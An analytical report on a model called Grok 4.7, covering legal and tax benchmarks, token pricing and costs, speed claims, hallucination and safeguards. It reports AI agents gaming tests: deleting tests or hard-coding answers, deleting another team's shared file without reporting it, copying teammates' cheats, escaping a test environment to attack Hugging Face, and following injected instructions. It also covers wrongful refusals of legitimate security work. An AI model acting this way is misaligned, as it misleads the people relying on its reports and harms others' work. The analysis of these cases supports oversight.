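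| Test | Tester | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work, Harvey's grading | Vals AI | 18.3% | 5.0% (Fable 5.2) | 7.1% |
| Legal work, no material hallucinations allowed | Artificial Analysis | 9.4% | 7.2% (Fable 5.2) | 8.6% |
| Tax work | Surge AI | 5.0% | 9.6% (Fable 5.1) | 4.8% |

Two separate testers found that Grok 4.7 leads on legal work, but the lead is large only under Harvey's own grading. The gaps in the second row are too small to mean much on 120 tasks. Grok 4.7 doesn't lead on tax work, which also requires reading a client's papers without missing anything. Fable 5.1 passed almost twice as many tax attempts as Grok 4.7, so the Harvey result isn't a sign that Grok 4.7 is generally better at careful professional work.

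Errors in Grok's documents may be why its advantage shrinks in the second row. Artificial Analysis found 0.74 material hallucinations per task in Grok 4.7's legal work, and 0.03 in GPT-6 Astra's. Over 120 tasks, that is about 89 misleading statements from Grok and four from Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had about the same rate as Grok, at 0.75, and one of Meta's models did much worse.

Going by the GDPval chart, judges who compare two documents should prefer Grok 4.7's to GPT-6 Astra's about 71% of the time. But on legal work, where Artificial Analysis checks every document against its sources, Grok makes about 25 times as many serious errors as Astra. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the GDPval judges are rewarding confident mistakes. However, Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer, which is why Artificial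 Analysis added the check.

Grok 4.7's legal drafts cover slightly more of the rubric criteria than Astra's, 92.8% against 90.6%. A firm whose lawyers verify every statement might reasonably choose Grok 4.7 for its fuller drafts, but a firm that wants to send documents out after a quick read has a much stronger reason to choose Astra.

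## What Grok 4.7 costs and how fast it runs

Grok 4.7 costs at most half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for new input and for output, and the price gap is wider with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. But most of an agent's input tokens are old text that it rereads, and Grok's rate for those is higher than Sol's and probably the same as Opus 5's. Grok 4.7 takes about twice as long per task as Grok 4.6, and measurements of whole tasks give little support to the claim that it is "twice as fast".

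### The price list

SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, a documentation page last updated on 10 October, gives these rates in dollars per million tokens:

| Service | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, prompt under 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Grok 4.7, longer prompt | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| Grok 4.7 Fast, prompt under 200,000 tokens | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 |
| Grok 4.7 Fast, longer prompt | $6.00 | $1.50 | $18.00 |
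| US-only processing, prompt under 200,000 tokens | $2.20 | $0.55 | $6.60 |
| US-only processing, longer prompt | $4.40 | $1.10 | $13.20 |

Cached input is text that SpaceXAI's servers have recently processed and can reuse. Output includes the model's thinking as well as the answer, so a customer may pay for thousands of tokens to get a one-line reply.

Grok 4.7 Fast is the same model on faster infrastructure. SpaceXAI sells it only in Cursor and Grok Build, so it isn't available through the API. API customers can instead pay double for priority processing, which moves their requests up the queue.

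SpaceXAI charges an extra half a cent for each web search or run of Python code on its servers. It also charges five cents for some requests that it blocks for breaking its usage rules.

Grok 4.7 has the same listed prices per token as Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI had already raised the price of cached input in August, but left the advertised prices of $2 and $6 unchanged. Cached input costs $0.30 per million tokens with Grok 4.5 and $0.50 with Grok 4.6 and 4.7.

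### Rivals' prices, and why sources disagree about Sol

| Model | Input | Output | Output tokens from Grok 4.7 for the price of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | $5 | $30 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4 | $20 | 3.3 |

OpenAI cut Sol's price from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 between the releases of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. Artificial Analysis's 12 August review of Grok 4.6 therefore correctly gave the old price, and SpaceXAI's September table correctly gave the new one. VeitB (2026) announced the cut on OpenAI's developer forum on 21 August, in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new price as promotional and lasting at least until 21 November.

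The cut also lowered Sol's other rates. According to IT之家's *OpenAI下调GPT-5.6 Sol模型价格，API与Credit费用降幅超20%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the rate for cached input fell from $0.50 to $0.40, and the rate for storing text in the cache fell from $6.25 to $5. The rates for long requests fell from $10 and $45 to $8 and $30.

In August, Grok was 60% cheaper than Sol for input and 80% cheaper for output. By the time SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, the differences had shrunk to 50% and 70%.

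### Working out the cost of a task

A task's token bill has three parts:

cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. It reads 2 million tokens in total and writes 50,000. The agent resends the same files and messages, so 1.8 million of the input tokens are cached. No prompt reaches 200,000 tokens.

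| Part of the bill | Grok 4.7 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| 1.8 million cached input tokens | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.72 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $0.30 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| **Total** | **$1.60** | **$3.15** | **$2.52** |

The cached rate for Opus 5 is an assumption. AICostLab's *Claude Opus 4 7 vs Grok 4* lists $0.50 for Opus 4.7, an earlier model with the same $5 and $25 prices. The example also leaves out charges for storing text in the cache, which would add at most 20 cents for Sol.

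With equal token use, Grok 4.7 costs about half as much as Opus 5 but nearly two-thirds as much as Sol. Its advantage depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. Here is the same task with different amounts of caching:

| Share of input cached | Grok 4.7 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok's cost as a share of Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.30 | $11.25 | $9.00 | 48% |
| 90% | $1.60 | $3.15 | $2.52 | 63% |
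| 95% | $1.45 | $2.70 | $2.16 | 67% |

The last row is the most realistic for a coding agent, because Artificial Analysis measured a 95% cache hit rate for Grok 4.7 in Grok Build. Grok's price advantage is therefore smallest on the long agent jobs that SpaceXAI designed the model for.

The higher cached rate also adds to the cost of tasks that reuse most of their input. The 40-step task with 90% of its input cached would cost $1.24 at Grok 4.5's rates and 29% more at Grok 4.7's.

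### When extra tokens cancel the lower price

Opus 5's output price is $25 and Grok 4.7's is $6, so Grok can write about 4.2 times as many tokens for the same output cost. But an agent that writes more usually also takes more steps, and it has to reread the growing record at each step, which adds to the input bill.

In the 40-step example, Grok would cost as much as Opus 5 if it used just under twice as many tokens of every kind ($3.15 ÷ $1.60), and as much as Sol if it used about 1.6 times as many. A customer who compared only output prices would expect a much larger margin.

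### What happens above 200,000 tokens

SpaceXAI applies the long-context rates to every token in a request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. In an example from Mem0, a company that makes memory software for AI agents, a customer who sends a 210,000-token prompt pays the higher rate on all 210,000 tokens, not just the last 10,000. Without caching, a 199,000-token prompt costs about 40 cents and a 210,000-token prompt costs 84 cents.

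Steps past the threshold can account for most of the cost of a long run. If an agent's record grows by 3,000 tokens at each step, it reaches the threshold at step 67. Every later step costs twice as much per token and has more tokens to read than the one before. If all but the newest 3,000 tokens are cached at each step, the input for a 160-step run would cost about $36, with nearly $33 of that coming after the threshold.

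If the harness instead replaced the record with a 20,000-token summary whenever it neared 200,000 tokens, the same 160 steps would cost about $9, including the cost of writing two summaries. Digital Matters recommends this kind of compaction, or splitting the work into smaller requests. A summary can leave out an instruction the agent still needs. Even so, a developer who plans to fill the whole 500,000-token window should estimate the cost first.

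### Measured cost and token use

Artificial Analysis runs models through a mixed set of tests called the Intelligence Index, and its results show how many tokens and how much time the models use in practice. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* gives these figures for the current version of the index:

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task | Wait for the first word of an answer |
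|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | $7.77 | 25.0 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | $6.18 | 20.5 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | $2.92 | 10.3 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 | 12.4 minutes | 29 seconds |

At xhigh, Grok 4.7 costs 66% more per task than Grok 4.6 and takes twice as long, almost certainly because it writes more. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at 78 tokens per second, or about 58,500 tokens in the 12.5 minutes it takes per task. If Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed, as SpaceXAI says, it writes about 117,000 tokens per task. Digital Matters also reported in September that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as much as Grok 4.6.

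Customers can pay for less output by choosing a lower effort setting. At low effort, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6's best score, cost 38% less and took slightly less time. Moving from high to xhigh effort adds $1.59 and four and a half minutes per task without changing the rounded score. On this index, the low and high settings are better value than the one SpaceXAI used for most of its launch results.

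The low setting is a risky default for programming, though, because Grok 4.7 at low effort scored about eight points lower on CursorBench than Grok 4.6 at xhigh.

These costs can't be compared with those from earlier versions of the index. Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task in August, $1.86 in September and $4.68 in November, although SpaceXAI never changed the model's price. The November figure is for the xhigh setting, which explains part of the rise, but the tests also changed. Version 4.3 included a science-coding test and a long-document reading test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that the current version drops both and adds FrontierCode and a set of scientific research tasks in a terminal.

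In July, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 used about 14,000 output tokens per task, over 60% fewer than Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 used few tokens compared with its rivals at the time, but the ratio of 117,000 to 14,000 also isn't a reliable measure of how much the output of the company's models has grown.

### Why coding costs so much in Grok Build

Grok 4.7 cost the most to run on the Coding Agent Index, at $15.35 per task. It averaged 174 steps and 17.1 million tokens per task, or about 98,000 tokens per step. If prompts grow steadily from almost nothing during a run, the last ones in an average run would be close to 200,000 tokens, and those in longer runs would pass the threshold.

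The bill is consistent with this. At the standard rates, 17.1 million tokens would cost about $11.40 with 95% of the input cached and the same proportion of output as Grok 4.6 had on the Intelligence Index. The actual cost was a third higher. Long-context rates probably explain much of the difference, although output may also have made up a larger share of Grok 4.7's tokens.

Developers may therefore be able to cut the cost by compacting the record earlier. They can do little to reduce the 174 steps except choose a lower effort setting or give the model smaller jobs.

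### Is it twice as fast?

SpaceXAI's slogan could mean either that Grok 4.7 produces text twice as fast as comparable models or that it finishes work in half the time. These are different claims because a model that produces text faster can still finish later if it writes more.

Franzen's (2026) *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* reported on launch day that SpaceXAI had not published a tokens-per-second figure for the fast variant and that independent speed measurements were not yet available. The best substitute is the measured speed of Grok 4.6, since SpaceXAI says it serves the two models at the same speed. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* put Grok 4.6 at 55 tokens per second and Sonnet 5, one of the four rivals in SpaceXAI's cost chart, at 70.

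Speeds vary with the load on a company's servers, and Grok 4.6 later reached the 78 tokens per second used in the estimate above. At that speed, Grok 4.7 would produce text at least twice as fast as a model running at 39 tokens per second or less. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or Sol may have been that slow in September, so the slogan could be true if it compares text speed with that of more expensive models.

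SpaceXAI's case is weaker still when speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Grok 4.6 took about 11 minutes per task at high effort, and Sonnet 5 took about seven. Grok 4.7 writes more than Grok 4.6 at the same speed, so it is unlikely to have closed that gap. SpaceXAI could object that the two models aren't comparable because Grok 4.6 was more capable than Sonnet 5.

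For a rival of at least equal ability, the Coding Agent Index has a direct comparison:

| Model and setting | Index score | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 42 | 36.6 minutes | 17.1 million |
| Fable 5.1, max | 52 | 36.3 minutes | 6.7 million |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 15.1 minutes | 1.9 million |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | 1.1 hours | 15.9 million |

Grok 4.7 took almost the same time as Fable 5.1 and scored ten points lower. It processed about 2.5 times as many tokens per minute, counting both input and output, but it also needed about 2.5 times as many tokens.

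Grok 4.7 is nearly twice as fast as Opus 5.5 at max effort. But SpaceXAI can't have had that model in mind, because Anthropic released it later. Opus 5.5 also scored much higher, at $12.61 per task. Fable 5.2 at medium effort, also a later release, scored higher than Grok 4.7 in less than half the time, at $2.89 per task.

Grok's average step took about 13 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Fable 5.2 at xhigh, which took 95 steps per task. A programmer who watches the agent and corrects it often might find Grok faster because they wait less between visible actions, but the shorter steps don't help someone who leaves it to finish alone.

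Grok 4.7 thinks before it answers, and at the default high setting the first word of its answer arrives after 42 seconds, compared with 16 for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's "same speed" evidently refers to how fast the model produces text once it has started.

Failed requests may cause small delays as well. Artificial Analysis found that 1.5% of requests to Grok 4.7 at xhigh failed, compared with none for Grok 4.6. At that rate, the harness would have to resend two or three requests in a run of 174 steps.

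### When the fast variant is worth paying for

Grok 4.7 Fast doubles the output speed, so more models are slow by comparison. But it costs $4 for input, the same as Sol and only a dollar less than Opus 5. Only Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much as Grok 4.7 Fast for both input and output. SpaceXAI's slogan therefore can't be true of both the fast variant's speed and its price when compared with most of the rivals in the company's chart.

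The variant can still be worth buying when a programmer is waiting for the result, but not for a job that runs overnight. At list prices, it would raise the cost of an average Coding Agent Index task from $15.35 to between $23 and $31, depending on how many requests exceed 200,000 tokens. It could save at most about 18 minutes per task, and probably less, because tests and other tools would run no faster. Each hour saved would therefore cost at least $25, and possibly more than $50.

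### Where "half the price" holds

The claim is most reliable for short jobs on new text, because there is no long record to process again and the request limits the length of the output. Summarizing a 100,000-token report in 2,000 tokens, including thinking, would cost about 21 cents with Grok 4.7, 44 cents with Sol and 55 cents with Opus 5. Low effort would help keep the thinking short.

Grok 4.7 may also be cheaper than Opus 5 for office work. In August, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 steps per task on the AA-Briefcase benchmark and used about half a billion input tokens in total. Opus 5 took about 103 steps per task and used two billion. If 95% of the input was cached and none was billed at long-context rates, it would cost roughly $290 with Grok 4.6 and $1,450 with Opus 5. Even if Grok 4.7 uses twice as many input tokens as Grok 4.6, its input would cost about 40%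 as much as Opus 5's.

In Cursor's launch tests, Grok 4.7 also cost about half as much as Opus 5 when both ran at their highest settings. But on long terminal jobs, Grok 4.7 in Grok Build cost more per task than Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

### Price changes since launch

SpaceXAI's October price list has the same rates for Grok 4.7 as the launch announcement. On 22 September, the day after Grok 4.7 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Both models improved on their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

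GPT-6 Sol has the same input price as Grok 4.7, so Grok is no longer "half the price" of OpenAI's mid-priced model. Grok's output is still 40% cheaper, but Grok may not be cheaper for running an agent. OpenAI charged a tenth of the input price for cached text with all three GPT-5.6 models. If it did the same for GPT-6 Sol, the 40-step repair in the earlier example would cost about $1.26, compared with $1.60 for Grok 4.7.

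Other companies were already matching or undercutting Grok's token prices. In Franzen's launch-day price table, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max costs the same as Grok 4.7, and GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of December, when both prices are due to double. Its input will then still be cheaper than Grok 4.7's, but its output will cost more.

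## Can it be trusted to work alone?

A benchmark score measures finished work that someone has graded. A customer who leaves Grok 4.7 to work alone for an afternoon gets the result and the model's own account of what it did, but rarely has time to read the many steps it took.

Suppose the online shop's new payment code still fails one test after three hours. The agent could fix the code, admit that the test still fails, or delete the test and report that all tests pass. The customer would see the same message whether the agent fixed the code or deleted the test, and might not discover the deletion until a buyer paid the wrong amount.

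In the best available evidence on this kind of conduct, published in December, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its test runs, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in fewer than one in twenty.

### How often agents cheated in Gray Swan's tests

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. On 1 December the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The reward hacking results give the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

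Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported these rates:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, so only Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7.

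GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out in mid-November, so their makers had two more months than SpaceXAI to work on the problem. Opus 5 is a fairer comparison, because customers could already buy it in September and SpaceXAI included it in its own cost chart. Opus 5 cheated less than a third as often as Grok 4.7.

According to Faisal, an agent could cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, or by crossing a boundary it should have respected. In one example, the agent had to free space in a shared build cache, which stores pieces of software that have already been compiled. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Because the deletion freed the space, the agent would have passed a simple check of the result.

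The 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. The results are still imprecise because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Faisal gives no interval for Grok 4.7, but it's possible to work out roughly how wide one could be. Precision would be worst if Grok cheated in every run of some scenarios and in none of the others. There would then be only 25 independent results:

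standard error = √(0.509 × 0.491 / 25) ≈ 10 percentage points

That gives a range of about 31% to 71%. Even 31% is far above the rates for Astra, Neon and the Claude models. But the rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the worst of the downloadable models fall within the range, so Grok's exact place near the bottom of the table is uncertain.

TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI and five other companies for comment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report, includes no reply from any of them.

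### What the cheating rate leaves open

Grok 4.7 would probably cheat on a smaller share of a customer's jobs than the 50.9% in Gray Swan's scenarios, because those scenarios presumably all contain a tempting shortcut, and many real jobs don't. If one job in 20 offered a similar shortcut and Grok took it half the time, it would cheat on about one job in 40. Astra, at its rate, would cheat on one in 2,500.

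The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. Grok might cheat half the time in every scenario, and a customer would then have to watch everything it does. If it instead cheats nearly always in some scenarios and never in others, the customer could keep it away from the kinds of work where it cheats.

The rate also doesn't distinguish minor cheating from serious cheating. A run in which the agent hard-codes the answer to one test counts the same as a run in which it deletes a colleague's file.

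Deciding what counts as cheating is hard too. Efroni notes that testers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni suggests planting a known loophole in each task, so that a program can check whether an agent used it. A judge's mistakes could move Grok's rate by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 40 points between Grok and most of the models in the table.

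Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it grades. It says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy.

A low rate isn't a guarantee, either. OpenAI's newer models lead Gray Swan's table. But in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive its automatic scorer, as Faisal recounts. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

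In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an academic test of agents that use tools, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only when models can find an honest solution. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.7 for work that takes many hours, where models often can't find one. Even the models at the top of Gray Swan's table may cheat more on such work than their scores suggest.

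### Finding a mistake and admitting it

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 "checks its own work more carefully". Gray Swan's result doesn't contradict this, because an agent can be good at finding faults and still hide them. In the payment example, the agent learns that the test fails by checking carefully. It then has to decide how to respond, and checking can also help it confirm that a cheat will pass.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 40 out of 100 jobs end with a fault that the agent can't repair:

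| Share of faults the agent finds | Share of those it reports | Faulty jobs the customer hears about | Faulty jobs the customer doesn't hear about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 16 | 24 |
| 95% | 50% | 19 | 21 |
| 80% | 95% | 30 | 10 |

Better reporting reveals fourteen more faulty jobs, compared with three more from better checking. An agent that finds nearly every fault but reports only half of them is not much use for checking its own work.

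A model can also recognize a rule and break it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in cybersecurity tests by having a language model read each agent's full reasoning and actions. An agent counted as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases.

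In tests by AISI, Britain's AI safety institute, every model tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI did not test a Grok model, so these results are evidence about AI agents in general.

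Grok 4.7's training could have made cheating more likely. If deleting a test or hard-coding an answer earns a reward during reinforcement learning, the model learns to do it more often. A longer run on harder tasks gives the model more chances to pick up such habits. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere. But OpenAI and Anthropic use reinforcement learning too, and their models cheat far less, so the method alone can't explain Grok's rate. A Gray Swan result for Grok 4.6 would help show whether the new training increased cheating, but neither Faisal nor InternetUA gives one.

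Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, denying it permission to delete shared files, and comparing its report with the harness's record of what it did. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes of this kind cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. That implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models in that study cheated much less than Grok 4.7 did in Gray Swan's study, so the effect on Grok could be smaller.

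The record is worth reading because agents often explain themselves in it. In the same paper, agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, usually presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Someone who reads only the final report would miss these rationales. In the other 28% of episodes, a reader of the record would have to judge from the agent's actions alone.

### When several agents share a job

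In a Grok Bot team, a second agent might catch a cheat that the first left out of its report, but it could also copy the cheat.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

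Review only partly deterred cheating, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, it recurred in 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These rates come from an experiment and may not match Grok Bot's, but the danger applies to any group of agents that shares messages and drafts. A company running several Bots should probably remove a rejected cheat from the shared thread as well as marking it rejected.

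Agents that read email and websites are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user. InternetUA reports that in Gray Swan's tests, the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The article gives no figure for Grok 4.7, and a customer should want to see one before giving a Bot the passwords to company accounts.

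### What it does when it doesn't know

Even an agent that doesn't cheat can mislead its user by confidently stating something false. Cross reports that Grok 4.7 had 47% accuracy and a 29% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis in which models answer difficult factual questions from memory.

The two percentages have different denominators:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

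hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The 29% applies only to the 53% of questions that Grok didn't get right. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 47 correctly and about 15 wrongly. It declined to answer most of the other 38, and its answers to the rest may have been partly correct.

When the model does give an answer, it is wrong about one time in four (15 out of 62, leaving out partly correct responses), which is the more practical figure for a user. These are hard questions, so the rate should be much lower in everyday use.

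The hallucination rate alone is a poor way to choose between models. Suppose a rival answers 70% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%. It also gives 15 wrong answers per 100 questions, but these are only 18% of its answers because it gets more questions right.

Grok's 29% shows that it often declines to answer when it lacks the answer, a useful habit in an agent. But the habit doesn't seem to carry over fully to long documents. Grok's legal documents often contained misleading statements, even though the model had been given the source papers. A long report contains hundreds of statements that the model might get wrong, while a quiz question requires only one decision about whether to answer.

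### The new safeguards

SpaceXAI's safety claims mostly address a different danger, that someone will use Grok 4.7 to do harm. It built the model with "an entirely new safeguard stack". Such a stack usually combines training the model to refuse dangerous requests with separate filters that screen what users send and what the model writes. SpaceXAI hasn't said what is in Grok 4.7's stack.

Dual-use requests are hard to filter because they can serve good or bad purposes. A question about how a software flaw works might come from an engineer trying to fix it or a criminal trying to exploit it, and a biologist studying a virus may need facts that could also help someone spread it. Stricter filters can stop more criminals, but they will also turn away more engineers and biologists.

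A safety score needs both the share of risky requests that the model lets through and the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on HackerBench v0.3. It gave no figure for legitimate security work, saying only that the model "rarely" blocks it.

The missing figure matters a lot because most requests are harmless. Suppose a security firm's staff send 1,000 requests, 50 of which are risky. At 3.3%, about two of the risky ones get through and the model blocks 48. The number of legitimate requests it blocks depends on what "rarely" means:

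| Legitimate requests blocked | Number out of 950 | Share of all blocked requests that were legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 16% |
| 5% | about 48 | 50% |
| 10% | 95 | 66% |

Wrongful refusals are especially disruptive when an agent works alone, because a single one can stop the job with nobody there to explain the request. If each step of a 100-step security audit had a 0.5% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 39% of audits would have at least one.

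HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test, so the company both decided which prompts count as risky and ran the model on them. It also changed the test between releases. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives corrected results for version 0.2, which may not be comparable with Grok 4.7's 3.3% on version 0.3.

The biology result comes from a benchmark made by LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists. SpaceXAI reported a score of 62.4% and said this put Grok 4.7 in first place. Deutscher described the benchmark as a test of whether models block malicious biology research, but SpaceXAI says the model also leads on helping with harmless tasks, so the score may combine the two. SpaceXAI doesn't explain the scoring, so 62.4% isn't necessarily the share of dangerous requests that Grok refused. It also doesn't give any rival's score, so the announcement doesn't show how large Grok's lead was.

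Gray Swan's tests of protection against chemical and biological misuse are more useful for comparing companies, because Gray Swan is an outside tester and runs them on 54 models. They measure the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, which in biology was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also found that safeguards weaken under sustained attack, so a low success rate for single prompts, like the one SpaceXAI reported for HackerBench, may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

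### What a model card would add

The missing details belong in a model card. According to xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models, covering capabilities, limitations, safety tests and intended use. It published cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.7 launch announcement doesn't mention a card, though xAI may have published one separately.

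The SpaceXAI card for Grok 4.6 covers jailbreaks, child safety, weapons and self-harm. It also includes two tests that are more relevant to whether users can believe the model. A version of MASK measures whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when pressured to lie. The other test measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. SpaceXAI changed the training so much that these results may not apply to Grok 4.7.

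SpaceXAI wrote in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that the model was "not intended for autonomous high-stakes decision-making" in areas such as medicine, law and finance without appropriate human oversight and validation by an expert. Two months later, the company's announcement of Grok 4.7 promoted the model's scores in law and clinical reasoning but included no such warning. Grok 4.7 is more capable than Grok 4.5, but it still needs that supervision because it cheats in half of its test runs. Any estimate of what Grok 4.7 would save a law firm or hospital should therefore include the cost of an expert's time.

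## Is SpaceXAI catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic?

SpaceXAI caught up with OpenAI and came close to Anthropic in August, when it released Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 didn't close the remaining gap, because both rivals had released better models by then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more models since, while Grok 4.7's successor is late.

### Three releases in 75 days

In July 2025, Grok 4, from Musk's AI company, ranked highest on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. By the following spring, the company had fallen behind. Grok 4.3 scored 53 in late April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had tied at 57.

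The recovery came in the summer:

| Model | Released | Days since the previous model | What SpaceXAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | about 70 | Three times as many parameters; training with Cursor |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 | Longer supplementary training; new fine-tuning examples |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 40 | Larger base model; longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks |

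Grok 4.5 was the biggest step. It scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026).

SpaceXAI reused much of that work for Grok 4.6. According to *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company had Grok 4.5 rewrite the fine-tuning examples for different subjects, harnesses and levels of reasoning effort, then used other models to filter out the bad ones. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5.

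Grok 4.7's gain was reportedly two points on the index in use at launch, and it is four points on the current one.

### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of scores on separate tests. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories (office work, coding, science and general knowledge), and each category counts for a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, and it also lists Grok 4.6's score on each test, so anyone can rebuild the total:

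| Test | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, office projects | 15% | 51.9% | 7.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA, work across business apps | 5% | 67.0% | 3.4 |
| GDP.pdf, questions on long documents | 5% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCode, changes to open-source programs | 15% | 19.8% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks | 15% | 2.9% | 0.4 |
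| CritPt, physics problems | 10% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, share of facts recalled | 10% | 46.2% | 4.6 |
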